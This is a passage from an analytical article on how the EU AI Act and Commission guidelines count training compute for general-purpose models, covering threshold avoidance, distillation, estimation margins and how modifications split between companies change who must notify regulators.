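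Researchers could separate these explanations by watching what developers do when a threshold moves. Nvidia redesigned its chips each time the US government changed its limits. If the Commission raised the EU threshold to 10^26, developers that had been holding back for legal reasons would soon train larger models, while those short of chips or money would carry on as before. Researchers could also compare developers that sell in Europe with those that don't, since only the first group has a reason to care about the EU threshold.

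There is even less evidence around 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. In 2024 Hooker noted that no deployed model met the Biden order's threshold, which was also 10^26 FLOP. On Epoch AI's list, the nearest estimate below 10^26 is 6.4 × 10^25, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the nearest above is 1.5 × 10^26, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch considers the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. The test should become more practical as the number of large models grows. Epoch projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

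### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A clear drop in a developer's training compute may have nothing to do with the law. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as the first model in the series that probably took less compute than its immediate predecessor. Previously, each new whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer.

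Epoch attributes the change to post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be built with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate and depends on the task.

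OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because the methods required a lot of testing and specially designed training data, and larger models made every test slower and more expensive. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a rival model from Anthropic, which would have been a "big disaster" for the company.

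Compute thresholds play no part in this explanation, and they would be an odd reason for OpenAI to cut back. Epoch estimates that the company had already trained several models with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it needed staff and procedures for the EU's extra duties regardless of GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was probably below 10^26 FLOP anyway, and California had not yet passed its law. OpenAI hadn't cut its overall use of computing either. Epoch reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments outside the final training run.

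GPT-5 is also relevant to the dispute between Heim and Koessler and their critics. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in Transformer, defended thresholds on the grounds that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That had become less true by September 2025. Epoch AI found that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, and that some of the largest training runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had not produced clearly better models. A developer with a good new method could match its rivals with far less compute, at least for a while.

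Epoch expected the effect to be temporary. Developers could expand post-training with little extra compute only because it started so small. Once post-training takes up a large share of total compute, tripling it comes close to tripling the total, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If that pattern holds, new methods can keep a developer under a threshold for one generation of models, but competition then pushes its compute back up.

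### What developers don't disclose

It is difficult to check from public data whether this happened in 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none from that year, and the gaps in its data were already growing before then. Of the 12 models on the list that developers announced or released in 2025, Epoch had high-precision estimates for three and no figure for five, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2023, Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models, and it says leading developers have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years.

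The Commission could test for bunching just below the threshold better than any outside researcher, because it can request developers' technical documentation. The AI Act requires this documentation even for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and it must cover the computational resources used for training. The exemption for open-source models would still leave gaps in the data just below the threshold.

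## What the European Union counts as training compute

A developer that doesn't want to shrink its model can instead look for a way of counting compute that gives a lower total. The AI Act leaves some room for this, because Article 51 refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, adds that this covers activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Neither text mentions failed experiments or a second model that wrote part of the training data.

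The European Commission dealt with such cases in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, so providers are free to disagree with the guidelines. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts compute differently should expect a dispute.

### What goes into the count

The general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, including all compute used to update its parameters. The annex also covers some work that a provider might be tempted to leave out.

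The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data isn't publicly accessible, including the compute for samples the provider throws away. In the annex's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that takes 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, while training on the best 10 takes 4.2 × 10^15. A rule that ignored the rejected answers would leave out more than two-thirds of the total.

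Under the Commission's rule, a provider that averages the parameters of several models, or starts training from the parameters of an existing one, must also count the compute used to train those models. Erben and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule for developers who combine several finished models into a "mixture of experts", a larger model that uses only some of its parts for each token. They would count only the part that took the most compute. Ten models trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 2 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 2 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule. That rule makes it harder to hide compute by splitting it among the parts, but it can overstate the combined model's capabilities. The Commission also doesn't specify how to count compute when the merged models were built from the same earlier model. Erben and colleagues would count the earlier model once, which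 seems the only sensible reading, since the developer trained it only once.

The count doesn't depend on the number format, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, finishes sooner but doesn't lower its count. Experimental networks called BitNet are a harder case because they replace most multiplications with simple additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual 6 operations per parameter per token could fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, which would cut a count of 6.3 × 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^23. But they derive the figure from the energy it takes to run a BitNet model, and neither energy nor running costs are a good basis for counting training operations.

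The count also continues after release. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as work on the same model, and tell the provider to monitor the model's compute throughout its life. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the threshold after another 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training by its provider. Other rules apply when a different company does the training. A provider could object that the recital mentions only activities before deployment, and the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on the question.

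### What stays out of the count

The annex lists six kinds of compute that providers can leave out, but gives reasons for only three. It also says that the list may change.

Compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, doesn't count as training compute because these tests measure the model without improving it. Counting it would also give developers near the threshold a reason to test less. The exclusion covers only "purely diagnostic" work, so it shouldn't apply if the developer goes on to train the model on its test answers. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a developer runs thousands of tests to choose which version of a model to release, since those tests improve the model that customers get without changing any parameters.

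Exploratory research does not count when it improves the model only through what people learned from it. This exclusion covers failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards. But a failed experiment can be hard to distinguish from a discarded sample, which does count. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of data at 4 × 10^23 FLOP each and trains on the best one. It must count 4 × 10^24 FLOP if the other nine are discarded samples, but only 4 × 10^23 if they are failed experiments. The annex's reasoning about the 100 samples supports the higher figure, but a developer that recorded each batch as a separate experiment would have some basis for claiming the lower one.

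Providers do not have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is already public, because they may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. This reasoning makes sense for text collected from the web, but much less for data the provider generated itself. The annex has no exception for such data, so a provider could apparently publish its own dataset and stop counting the compute used to make it. The main deterrent is that competitors could then use the data too. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would also exclude open resources, but suggest that regulators may still need to count those the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the model.

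The annex doesn't explain why it excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues suggest a reason, which is that nobody can reliably work out how much of an auxiliary model's training compute contributes to the main model's capability. The exclusion covers only the training of the reward model. Running it isn't on the list of exclusions, so the general rule presumably applies. Running it could take a lot of compute, because a reward model as big as the main one uses about as much compute to read an answer as the main model used to write it.

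The European Union doesn't count the compute used to recalculate activations, the intermediate results a model produces as it processes a token. Training needs these results again to work out how to correct the parameters, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and calculate them a second time. Recalculating all of them raises the compute per token from 6 operations per parameter to 8 without changing the finished model. Excluding the extra 2 operations gives identical models the same count whether or not their developers recalculated activations.

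The formula based on parameters and tokens already excludes recomputation. A provider that works from chip records has to subtract it, and the result depends on how much the provider claims to have recomputed. If the chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations, subtracting full recomputation lowers the count to 9 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. If the provider recomputed only half the activations, the count is 1.03 × 10^25, which is over it.

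The remaining exclusion is the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, which can be far larger than any of these.

### The research centre's narrower test

Erben and colleagues draw the line differently. They call their approach inclusion by default, though the default covers only computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. In unclear cases, they ask two questions:

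- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs specific to this model, which depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. AlphaGo Zero's search for good moves counts under the second question, because the search relied on the program's current ability and the results would have been much less useful for training anything else. Text that a model writes once and the developer stores doesn't count, since the developer could use it to train any number of other models.

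Under the test, only part of the compute used in a single training stage may count. Erben and colleagues apply it to Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. In one stage, a group of models wrote answers to a set of prompts, another model graded them, and Tülu then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The compute for writing and grading the answers doesn't count, because other developers could reuse the results. The compute for training on the pairs counts, including what was used to run a frozen copy of Tülu that the method needs for comparison. The counted compute was about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly one part in 80,000 of the original training compute, but this training still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

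Erben and colleagues have good practical reasons for leaving out reusable synthetic data. An auditor can't easily tell which texts in a dataset came from a model, or how many rejected drafts each one required. They also think a company that generates data itself should be treated the same as one that buys it. But the AI Act's recital explicitly counts synthetic data generation, as they acknowledge, and the Commission could hardly ignore that in its guidelines.

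They also propose two rules to deal with imprecision. The first is the geometric mean mentioned earlier, which combines the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. For estimates of 9.0 × 10^24 and 12.6 × 10^24, which differ by the average factor of 1.4, it comes to:

√(9.0 × 12.6) ≈ 10.6

The model would be over the threshold, and the provider couldn't avoid this by choosing the method that gives the lower estimate. (An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 10.5.) When the higher estimate is 1.4 times the lower one, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one. Erben and colleagues round this up to 20% for their other rule, which lets a provider leave out smaller items that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

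They argue that an error of this size hardly matters when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But it would matter to the developers most likely to avoid the threshold, because their models are close to it. If a provider could leave out almost 20% of its compute, a model trained with nearly 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could fall below 10^25.

### One model, three totals

The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier, with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, illustrates how much the definition matters. Suppose the developer then improves it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. A simple program checks the answers, and the developer uses only the most useful ones for updates. The developer also trains the model on private synthetic data that it could reuse for other models. The table's figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

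| Work | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues' test | Parameter updates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answers generated for reinforcement learning | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Private, reusable synthetic data | 2.2 | – | – |
| **Total** | **11.4** | **9.2** | **7.2** |

Only the Commission's count puts the model over the threshold of 10. Generating the answers takes more than twice as much computation as the updates, even though generating a token takes a third as much as learning from it. This would happen if the model wrote nearly seven tokens for every one the developer used in an update.

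The last column has a practical use. For models without systemic risk, the annex counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, including in the 10^23 FLOP test for whether a model is likely to be general-purpose. A provider could therefore have two correct figures for the same model, and would have to use the larger one when checking it against the 10^25 threshold.

In this example, 45% of the compute goes on work other than pre-training. With pre-training of 6.3, that share must reach 37% for the total to cross the threshold. There is little public evidence on how often the share is that high. At the 20% that Erben and colleagues cite for DeepSeek's R1, the total in the example would be only 7.9. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 suggests that developers had strong reasons to expand the later stages from 2025 onwards. But few developers disclose how they divide their compute,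 so outsiders can't tell how many models now have totals that depend on the counting rules.

### The 30% margin and "best judgement"

The rule that an estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's "best judgement", was a late addition. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the guidelines with the draft from earlier that year, lists the specific margin among the changes. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training has finished.

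Suppose the developer in the example records 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in its technical documentation. The Commission measures the 30% margin from the reported estimate, so the margin runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP and includes the true figure of 11.4 × 10^24. The lowest estimate whose margin would include the true figure is 8.8 × 10^24. An estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 would be too low, even though it is only 30% below the true figure, because its margin would end at 10.4 × 10^24.

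None of this changes the threshold. The presumption of systemic risk depends on the compute actually used, so a model trained with 11.4 × 10^24 FLOP is over the threshold even if its provider reasonably estimated 9.0 × 10^24. The margin affects whether the provider estimated properly. Whether the provider broke the law depends mostly on what it knew and when.

The developer cannot rely on the margin if its engineers had already calculated 11.4, or if it ran both methods, got 9.0 and 12.6, and reported the lower figure without a reason to trust it more. The guidelines let it choose a method but require it to document its assumptions and the uncertainty in its estimate. Those records would show whether it had a technical reason for the choice.

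The provider may instead have honestly estimated 9.0 before training and found out later that the total was 11.4. In that case the estimate was acceptable, but the provider would be in breach if it didn't notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The duty could arise even earlier, because the guidelines say that a provider may have to notify during training if it can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". An estimate of 9.0 with a wide margin of error might meet that description.

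A provider could also report a low figure by leaving out some of its compute. If the developer excluded its private synthetic data, as Erben and colleagues recommend, it would report 9.2, which is within 30% of the true figure. But the Commission introduced that margin because compute is difficult to measure, and this developer measured its compute correctly and then omitted part of it. The developer could argue in court that the guidelines misinterpret the Act, but it couldn't credibly say that 9.2 was its best estimate of what the guidelines told it to count.

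The hardest case is a provider that makes an honest mistake and never discovers it. The AI Act requires the provider to notify within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, whether or not the provider noticed, so taken literally, the provider has missed the deadline. The guidelines suggest that the Commission wouldn't penalise a careful estimate within the margin, but this isn't explicit in them and they wouldn't bind a court. With or without a penalty, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

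### Distillation

The parent model in the annex's last exclusion is the "teacher" in distillation. The "student" model may be trained on text the teacher generates, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. Either way, the student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it.

Suppose the synthetic data in the worked example came from a teacher with 400 billion parameters, which the same developer had trained on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher wrote 2.75 trillion tokens for the student:

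Training the teacher: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Writing the data: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2.75 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission counts the compute the teacher used to write the text, because the data is private, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total therefore stays at 1.14 × 10^25. Including the teacher's training would raise it to 5.9 × 10^25, so leaving it out removes about 80% of the compute behind the student. It would also be easy to bring this student under the threshold. If the teacher had written half as much text, the total would have been 1.03 × 10^25, still over the threshold, but with a third as much it would have been 9.9 × 10^24, just under it.

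Excluding distillation probably weakens the link between a model's compute count and its capabilities more than any other exclusion, because a teacher model passes its abilities directly to the student model. Excluded experiments may use more compute across a whole company, but their benefits are spread over many models and reach them through what the staff have learned.

The Commission had apparently planned to close this gap. Casper and colleagues, writing before it published the final guidelines, cite its draft as support for including teacher models. They prefer this approach to a 2024 proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which allowed what they call the "distillation loophole". The final annex matches the industry group's proposal on this point, without explanation.

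There is a reasonable case for the change. A developer may use one teacher for dozens of students, some of them tiny. A 3-billion-parameter model for phones, trained on 2 trillion tokens, takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding all of the 400-billion-parameter teacher's compute would raise the small model's count more than a thousandfold and put it well over the threshold, even though it would be far less capable than its teacher. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students wouldn't work either, because each student's count would fall whenever the developer trained another one. Erben and colleagues take a position similar to the Commission's. They would count the compute a frozen teacher uses for a particular student, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

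The best-known real example is V3, which DeepSeek trained partly by distilling R1. Casper and colleagues point out that the widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 leaves out the cost of R1. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pre-trained base, so only R1's later training stages added compute. If those stages made up 20% of R1's total, including them would raise V3's count from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the EU threshold. The example shows that a published figure can leave out the cost of a teacher model, but it isn't evidence that a developer has used distillation to get under a threshold.

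A developer also can't be sure that the exclusion will protect it. The main text of the guidelines says that everything a provider develops from its large pre-training run is part of the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that blur a model's boundaries. If a student counts as a later version of its teacher, it inherits the teacher's status and its own compute total hardly matters. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) similarly concludes, for the lower threshold, that smaller variants of a large model are still general-purpose if the large one passed the test. That view is hard to reconcile with the annex, which leaves out the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, those words could also exempt a model's own earlier training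 when the developer distils the model into itself, but the annex's rule that all parameter updates count should prevent this.

It also matters whether the developer sells the teacher model in the EU. If it does, the Commission will already have information about the teacher and its risks, and a similar but weaker student adds less risk. If the developer keeps the teacher for internal use and releases only the student, the rules for models on the EU market may cover only the student. The Commission could still designate the student as carrying systemic risk, but it would first have to find out how capable the student was.

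### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues propose a much wider count, covering all the compute a developer spends on a project before the final system is ready. This includes training teacher models, preparing data and exploring branches that the developer later abandons. They would even include recomputed activations, on the grounds that the chips did the work. That seems a mistake, because recomputation reflects the developer's hardware memory and nothing about the model. Their argument is stronger for teachers and abandoned branches, because under a narrow definition a developer could relabel useful work to avoid counting it. They accept that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that helps several later models, and they don't explain how to treat a small student model with a large teacher. They suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or families of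 models instead, which would avoid the question.

They would leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training often improves a model's general abilities too, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission excludes safety tests but has no exemption for safety training. The lack of an exemption probably makes little difference to developers at present. If safety training used 1% of the compute in the worked example, leaving it out would lower the count from 11.4 to 11.3.

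Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for money, so that exceeding either one would trigger the rules. Generating data by machine uses a lot of compute, so a developer could lower its total by hiring writers, which costs more but uses no compute. This would be hard in the worked example, where the developer would have to replace about 1.75 trillion tokens of synthetic text, or more than a trillion words, to get under the threshold. It is more plausible for small sets of expert examples, but generating those takes little compute anyway. Erben and colleagues add that cost is harder to define, since a regulator would have to decide whether to include salaries and experiments, and that the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year.

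A money threshold would be more useful when a developer buys its synthetic data from another company. The Commission's rule covers private synthetic data no matter who generated it, but the buyer may know only what it paid, not how many operations the seller used. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from the price in such cases, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset that has no quoted price.

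Their most practical proposal is an itemised report, with a separate entry for each activity, the calculation behind it and the reason for any exemption. The guidelines require much less. A provider that notifies the Commission has to give its total to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. Itemised figures would be more useful because the Commission could recalculate the total if it changed its rules or disagreed with an exclusion. In the worked example, the Commission could calculate totals of 7.2, 9.2 or 11.4 × 10^24, or 5.9 × 10^25 with the teacher included, and see which decisions had kept the model below the threshold.

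## Dividing a model's training between companies

A developer could also try to lower its count by leaving part of the training to another company. Suppose company A trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and company B trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24. Neither company has used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the finished model has taken 1.19 × 10^25. Whether anyone has to notify the Commission depends largely on whether B was working for A.

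### What a company does to its own model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, and any later work on it by the provider, or by someone else on the provider's behalf, is part of the same model. If A carried out both stages itself, it would have one model trained with 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP and would have to notify the Commission, even if it gave the second version a new name or waited a year before training it.

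The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the draft from that April, contained a looser rule, under which a provider could create a distinct model by modifying its own. For the systemic-risk duties, the modification had to use more than a third of the 10^25 compute threshold. Providers might then have argued that the new model's compute count started again from zero. The final version rules this out because the original provider's later work is "never a new model", according to Orrick's comparison of the two texts.

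### The one-third criterion

The guidelines treat a company differently if it is independent of the original provider and not acting on its behalf. Such a "downstream modifier" becomes the provider of the modified model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

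A third of A's 9.0 × 10^24 is 3.0 × 10^24, so B is just under the limit. B's modification is still very large. If the model has 70 billion parameters, A trained it on about 21.4 trillion tokens and B on another 6.9 trillion. B's training would take about 11 days on the 8,000-chip cluster from the earlier example.

B may not know how much compute A used. A has to record the figure for regulators, but compute isn't among the items that the European Commission lists, in its answers to common questions, as information for companies building on a model. If B can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed limit:

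- If the original model carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- If it doesn't, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

A's model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the lower figure would apply, and B would exceed it 87 times over. B therefore has a strong reason to find out how much compute A used. The fallback limits are nearly always stricter than a third of the compute actually used, because they are based on the smallest amount that would normally put a model in each class.

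Even if B knows A's figure, it can't be sure of being under the limit. B's compute is only 3% below it, while the Commission allows A's estimate to be off by 30%. If A really used 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is a third of that, or 2.87 × 10^24, and B has exceeded it.

The limit also depends on how A used its compute, because only compute used for parameter updates counts for a model without systemic risk. If A used 0.9 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data, the limit would be a third of the remaining 8.1 × 10^24, or 2.7 × 10^24. B would then exceed the limit, assuming it used all its compute for updates. The rest of this section assumes that both companies used all their compute for parameter updates and that A's figure is exact.

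### Who has to notify

If the one-third criterion decides the matter, nobody has to notify. A's model is below 10^25 FLOP, and B isn't a provider.

Article 51 on its own suggests a different answer. Its presumption of systemic risk applies to a model's cumulative compute, whether or not one company did all the training. Since the Commission's annex includes the compute behind any existing parameters a provider starts from, the modified model's total is 1.19 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

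It is unclear who the modified model's provider is. Under Article 3, the provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If B sells the modified model under its own name, the Commission could argue that B developed it and had to notify within two weeks. B would reply that A developed the model and B only modified it. The guidelines acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. A is unlikely to be the provider, because it took no part in the later training and may not know about it.

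The Commission's draft guidelines covered this case. A modifier would be presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original model was below the threshold, the modifier knew or should have known how much compute that model took, and the combined total was above 10^25. The Commission explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks, since the original provider had no duty to do so. This condition would have applied to B, but it isn't in the final guidelines.

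The Commission may have dropped it as unnecessary, since Article 51 already refers to cumulative compute, or it may have wanted to spare modifiers from the duties. B would be unwise to rely on the second explanation, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the Commission could argue that taking a model over the systemic-risk threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk. That seems the better reading, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for assessing a model that a modifier had taken over the threshold.

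If B had used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be over the one-third limit and would presumably be the provider of a model trained with 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP, so there would be much less doubt that it had to notify. The criterion therefore creates a second notch, where 7% more compute could move B from having no provider duties to having all those that apply to systemic-risk models.

### Subsidiaries, contractors and customers

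The finished model has the same compute in every row of this table, but the company responsible for it changes.

| Relationship between A and B | Who has to notify |
|---|---|
| B independently modifies A's model and sells its own version | Nobody by the one-third criterion, but probably B under Article 51 |
| B is A's contractor, and A sells the finished model | A |
| B is A's subsidiary and does the work for A, which sells the model | A |
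| B commissioned the original model from A and sells the finished one | B |
| A and B develop the model as a consortium | Usually the consortium's coordinator |

In an example from the guidelines, if company A has company B develop a model on its behalf and A places the model on the market, A is the provider. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran drew the same conclusion from the draft guidelines in *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. A would know the planned total compute when it hired B, so it might have to notify the Commission before B started training.

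If B licenses a model that A developed for the general market, B is an independent modifier, but if B commissioned the model from A, B is the provider of the whole model, including the part A trained. The two contracts could look much alike, since in both B pays A and receives the parameters, and the companies would have a reason to describe a commission as a licence. The guidelines say that such examples need case-by-case assessment, so the contract's label shouldn't decide B's status.

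A customer may also fine-tune a model through the provider's online service without receiving the parameters. A footnote in the guidelines says control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If A keeps the parameters and runs the training on B's data, the Commission could treat the modification as A's, and A would have to notify the Commission.

The guidelines don't cover company groups. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so common ownership alone may not make its work the parent's. But a subsidiary that trains the parent's model on the parent's instructions is acting on the parent's behalf. The answer is less clear if the subsidiary runs its own research and sells its own version. The Commission would probably look at who controls the parameters and who decided on the training. Some US state laws, by contrast, have express rules on affiliates.

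A couldn't get around these rules by letting an independent B improve the model and then taking back the improved version. The annex would require A to count the compute behind B's parameters, bringing A's total to 1.19 × 10^25. To stay below the threshold, A would have to leave the better version to B, a large sacrifice to avoid a notification.

Hacker and Holweg write in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a 2025 article on the AI Act, that firms "will – and should – seek to structure their role" to reduce the risk of becoming providers. They also think a company could become a provider regardless of how much compute it uses. Under the Act, a company that puts its name on another's high-risk AI system becomes that system's provider, and they would apply the same rule to general-purpose models by analogy. B would then be the provider if it sold the model as its own. They think B could avoid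 this by choosing a fanciful product name, but that name could be a trademark, and the Act's definition of a provider also covers companies that market a model under their own trademark.

### Companies that only rent out machines

A cloud company that only rents chips to a developer is very unlikely to be the provider, because it neither develops the model nor places it on the market under its own name. The guidelines have no example of this, but under them a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to a repository hosted by another company. A company that rents out chips for training has even less contact with the model's users than one that hosts the model.

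Compute counts toward the customer's model wherever the machines are. If A rented chips from three cloud companies and used 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each, its total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though each cloud company handled only a third of it.

If the cloud company rents out chips and also trains the model for a customer that sells it, the cloud company is a contractor and still not the provider. If the cloud company modifies a model for its own purposes and sells the result, it is a downstream modifier, and the one-third criterion applies.

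### Repeated modifications

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines leave open whether several modifications by the same company count together. B could add 2 × 10^24 FLOP in spring and another 2 × 10^24 in autumn, keeping each modification below the limit of 3.0 × 10^24 even though together they exceed it. Adding them up would fit the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, but that rule covers work by or for the provider, and B would argue that it isn't a provider.

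If company C modifies B's version of A's model, it isn't clear whether "the original model" means A's version or B's. If it means the version each company received, each may add up to a third of that version's training compute, so the total can grow by a factor of 4/3 at every step. It could rise from 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to 12, 16 and then 21 × 10^24 over three modifications, and to almost 9 × 10^25 after eight, without any company exceeding its own limit. If it always means A's version, eight companies could still bring the total to 3.3 × 10^25.

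Companies are more likely to divide a model's training by accident than by design. A group that planned it would look like a consortium, or like contractors working for whoever sold the final model. But when developers publish their models' parameters, others can build on them one after another without any agreement.

### Why the Commission set a high bar

The Commission wants most companies to be able to adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It says in its answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines borrow from EU product law, under which a product may count as new only after important changes. They say a large modification should bring duties because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how it will affect systemic risk.

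The Commission set the limit relative to the original model to treat large and small models alike. Training on 1 trillion extra tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 7 billion parameters and ten times as much for one with 70 billion. A fixed limit between those amounts would cover only the larger model, even if the extra data changed both to a similar degree. If both models were originally trained on the same amount of data, the extra training is the same fraction of the original compute for each, so a relative limit would cover both or neither.

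The draft used fixed limits. A modifier would have taken on the ordinary provider duties at about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 FLOP that the draft proposed as the test for a general-purpose model. For A's model, the final limit is 900 times higher. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, stated that no publicly available model then met even the draft limits. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the one-third limit today and expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

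### Small modifications with large effects

The main objection is that a company can change a model substantially with far less than a third of the compute originally used to train it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a limit based on fine-tuning compute would miss changes that increase risk but take little compute, such as removing a model's safeguards. It adds that developers could stop just below the limit or restructure their training to use less compute.

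The fine-tuning described earlier, which improved a small model's school mathematics, took about 2% of the compute used to train the model originally. If the later training that produced DeepSeek's R1 made up 20% of the total compute, it took about 25% as much as training the base model. An independent company could have done either and stayed under the one-third limit.

Hacker and Holweg warn that if organisations that modify a model escaped the provider rules, one could fine-tune a model with systemic risk on hate speech and release a much more dangerous chatbot without having to assess the risks. The original provider wouldn't be responsible for the fine-tuning either. They propose combining a compute limit with "consequence scanning", a structured check for new or increased risks. This would catch more of the dangerous changes, but a company would have to judge the risks of its work before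 it knew which rules applied.

The guidelines leave room for a similar approach. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* emphasises that the one-third figure is only indicative and that the main test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change substantially. That makes the rule harder to game but also less predictable. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces much of the remaining uncertainty to the Act's failure to define an AI model clearly, which leaves doubt about whether some modified models are regulated at all.

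Modifications that use little compute also weaken the 10^25 threshold. If B used only 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP to make A's model much more capable, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24. Neither the one-third criterion nor Article 51's presumption would then apply. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would have to establish that B was the provider before imposing the duties on B.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

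Regulators could instead test how much a modification has changed the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, sets out two ways to do this.

Their preferred method compares the two versions' scores on four broad capabilities and adds up the differences. Suppose A's model scores 3, 4, 2 and 5, and B's version scores 3.5, 4, 3 and 5:

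0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.5

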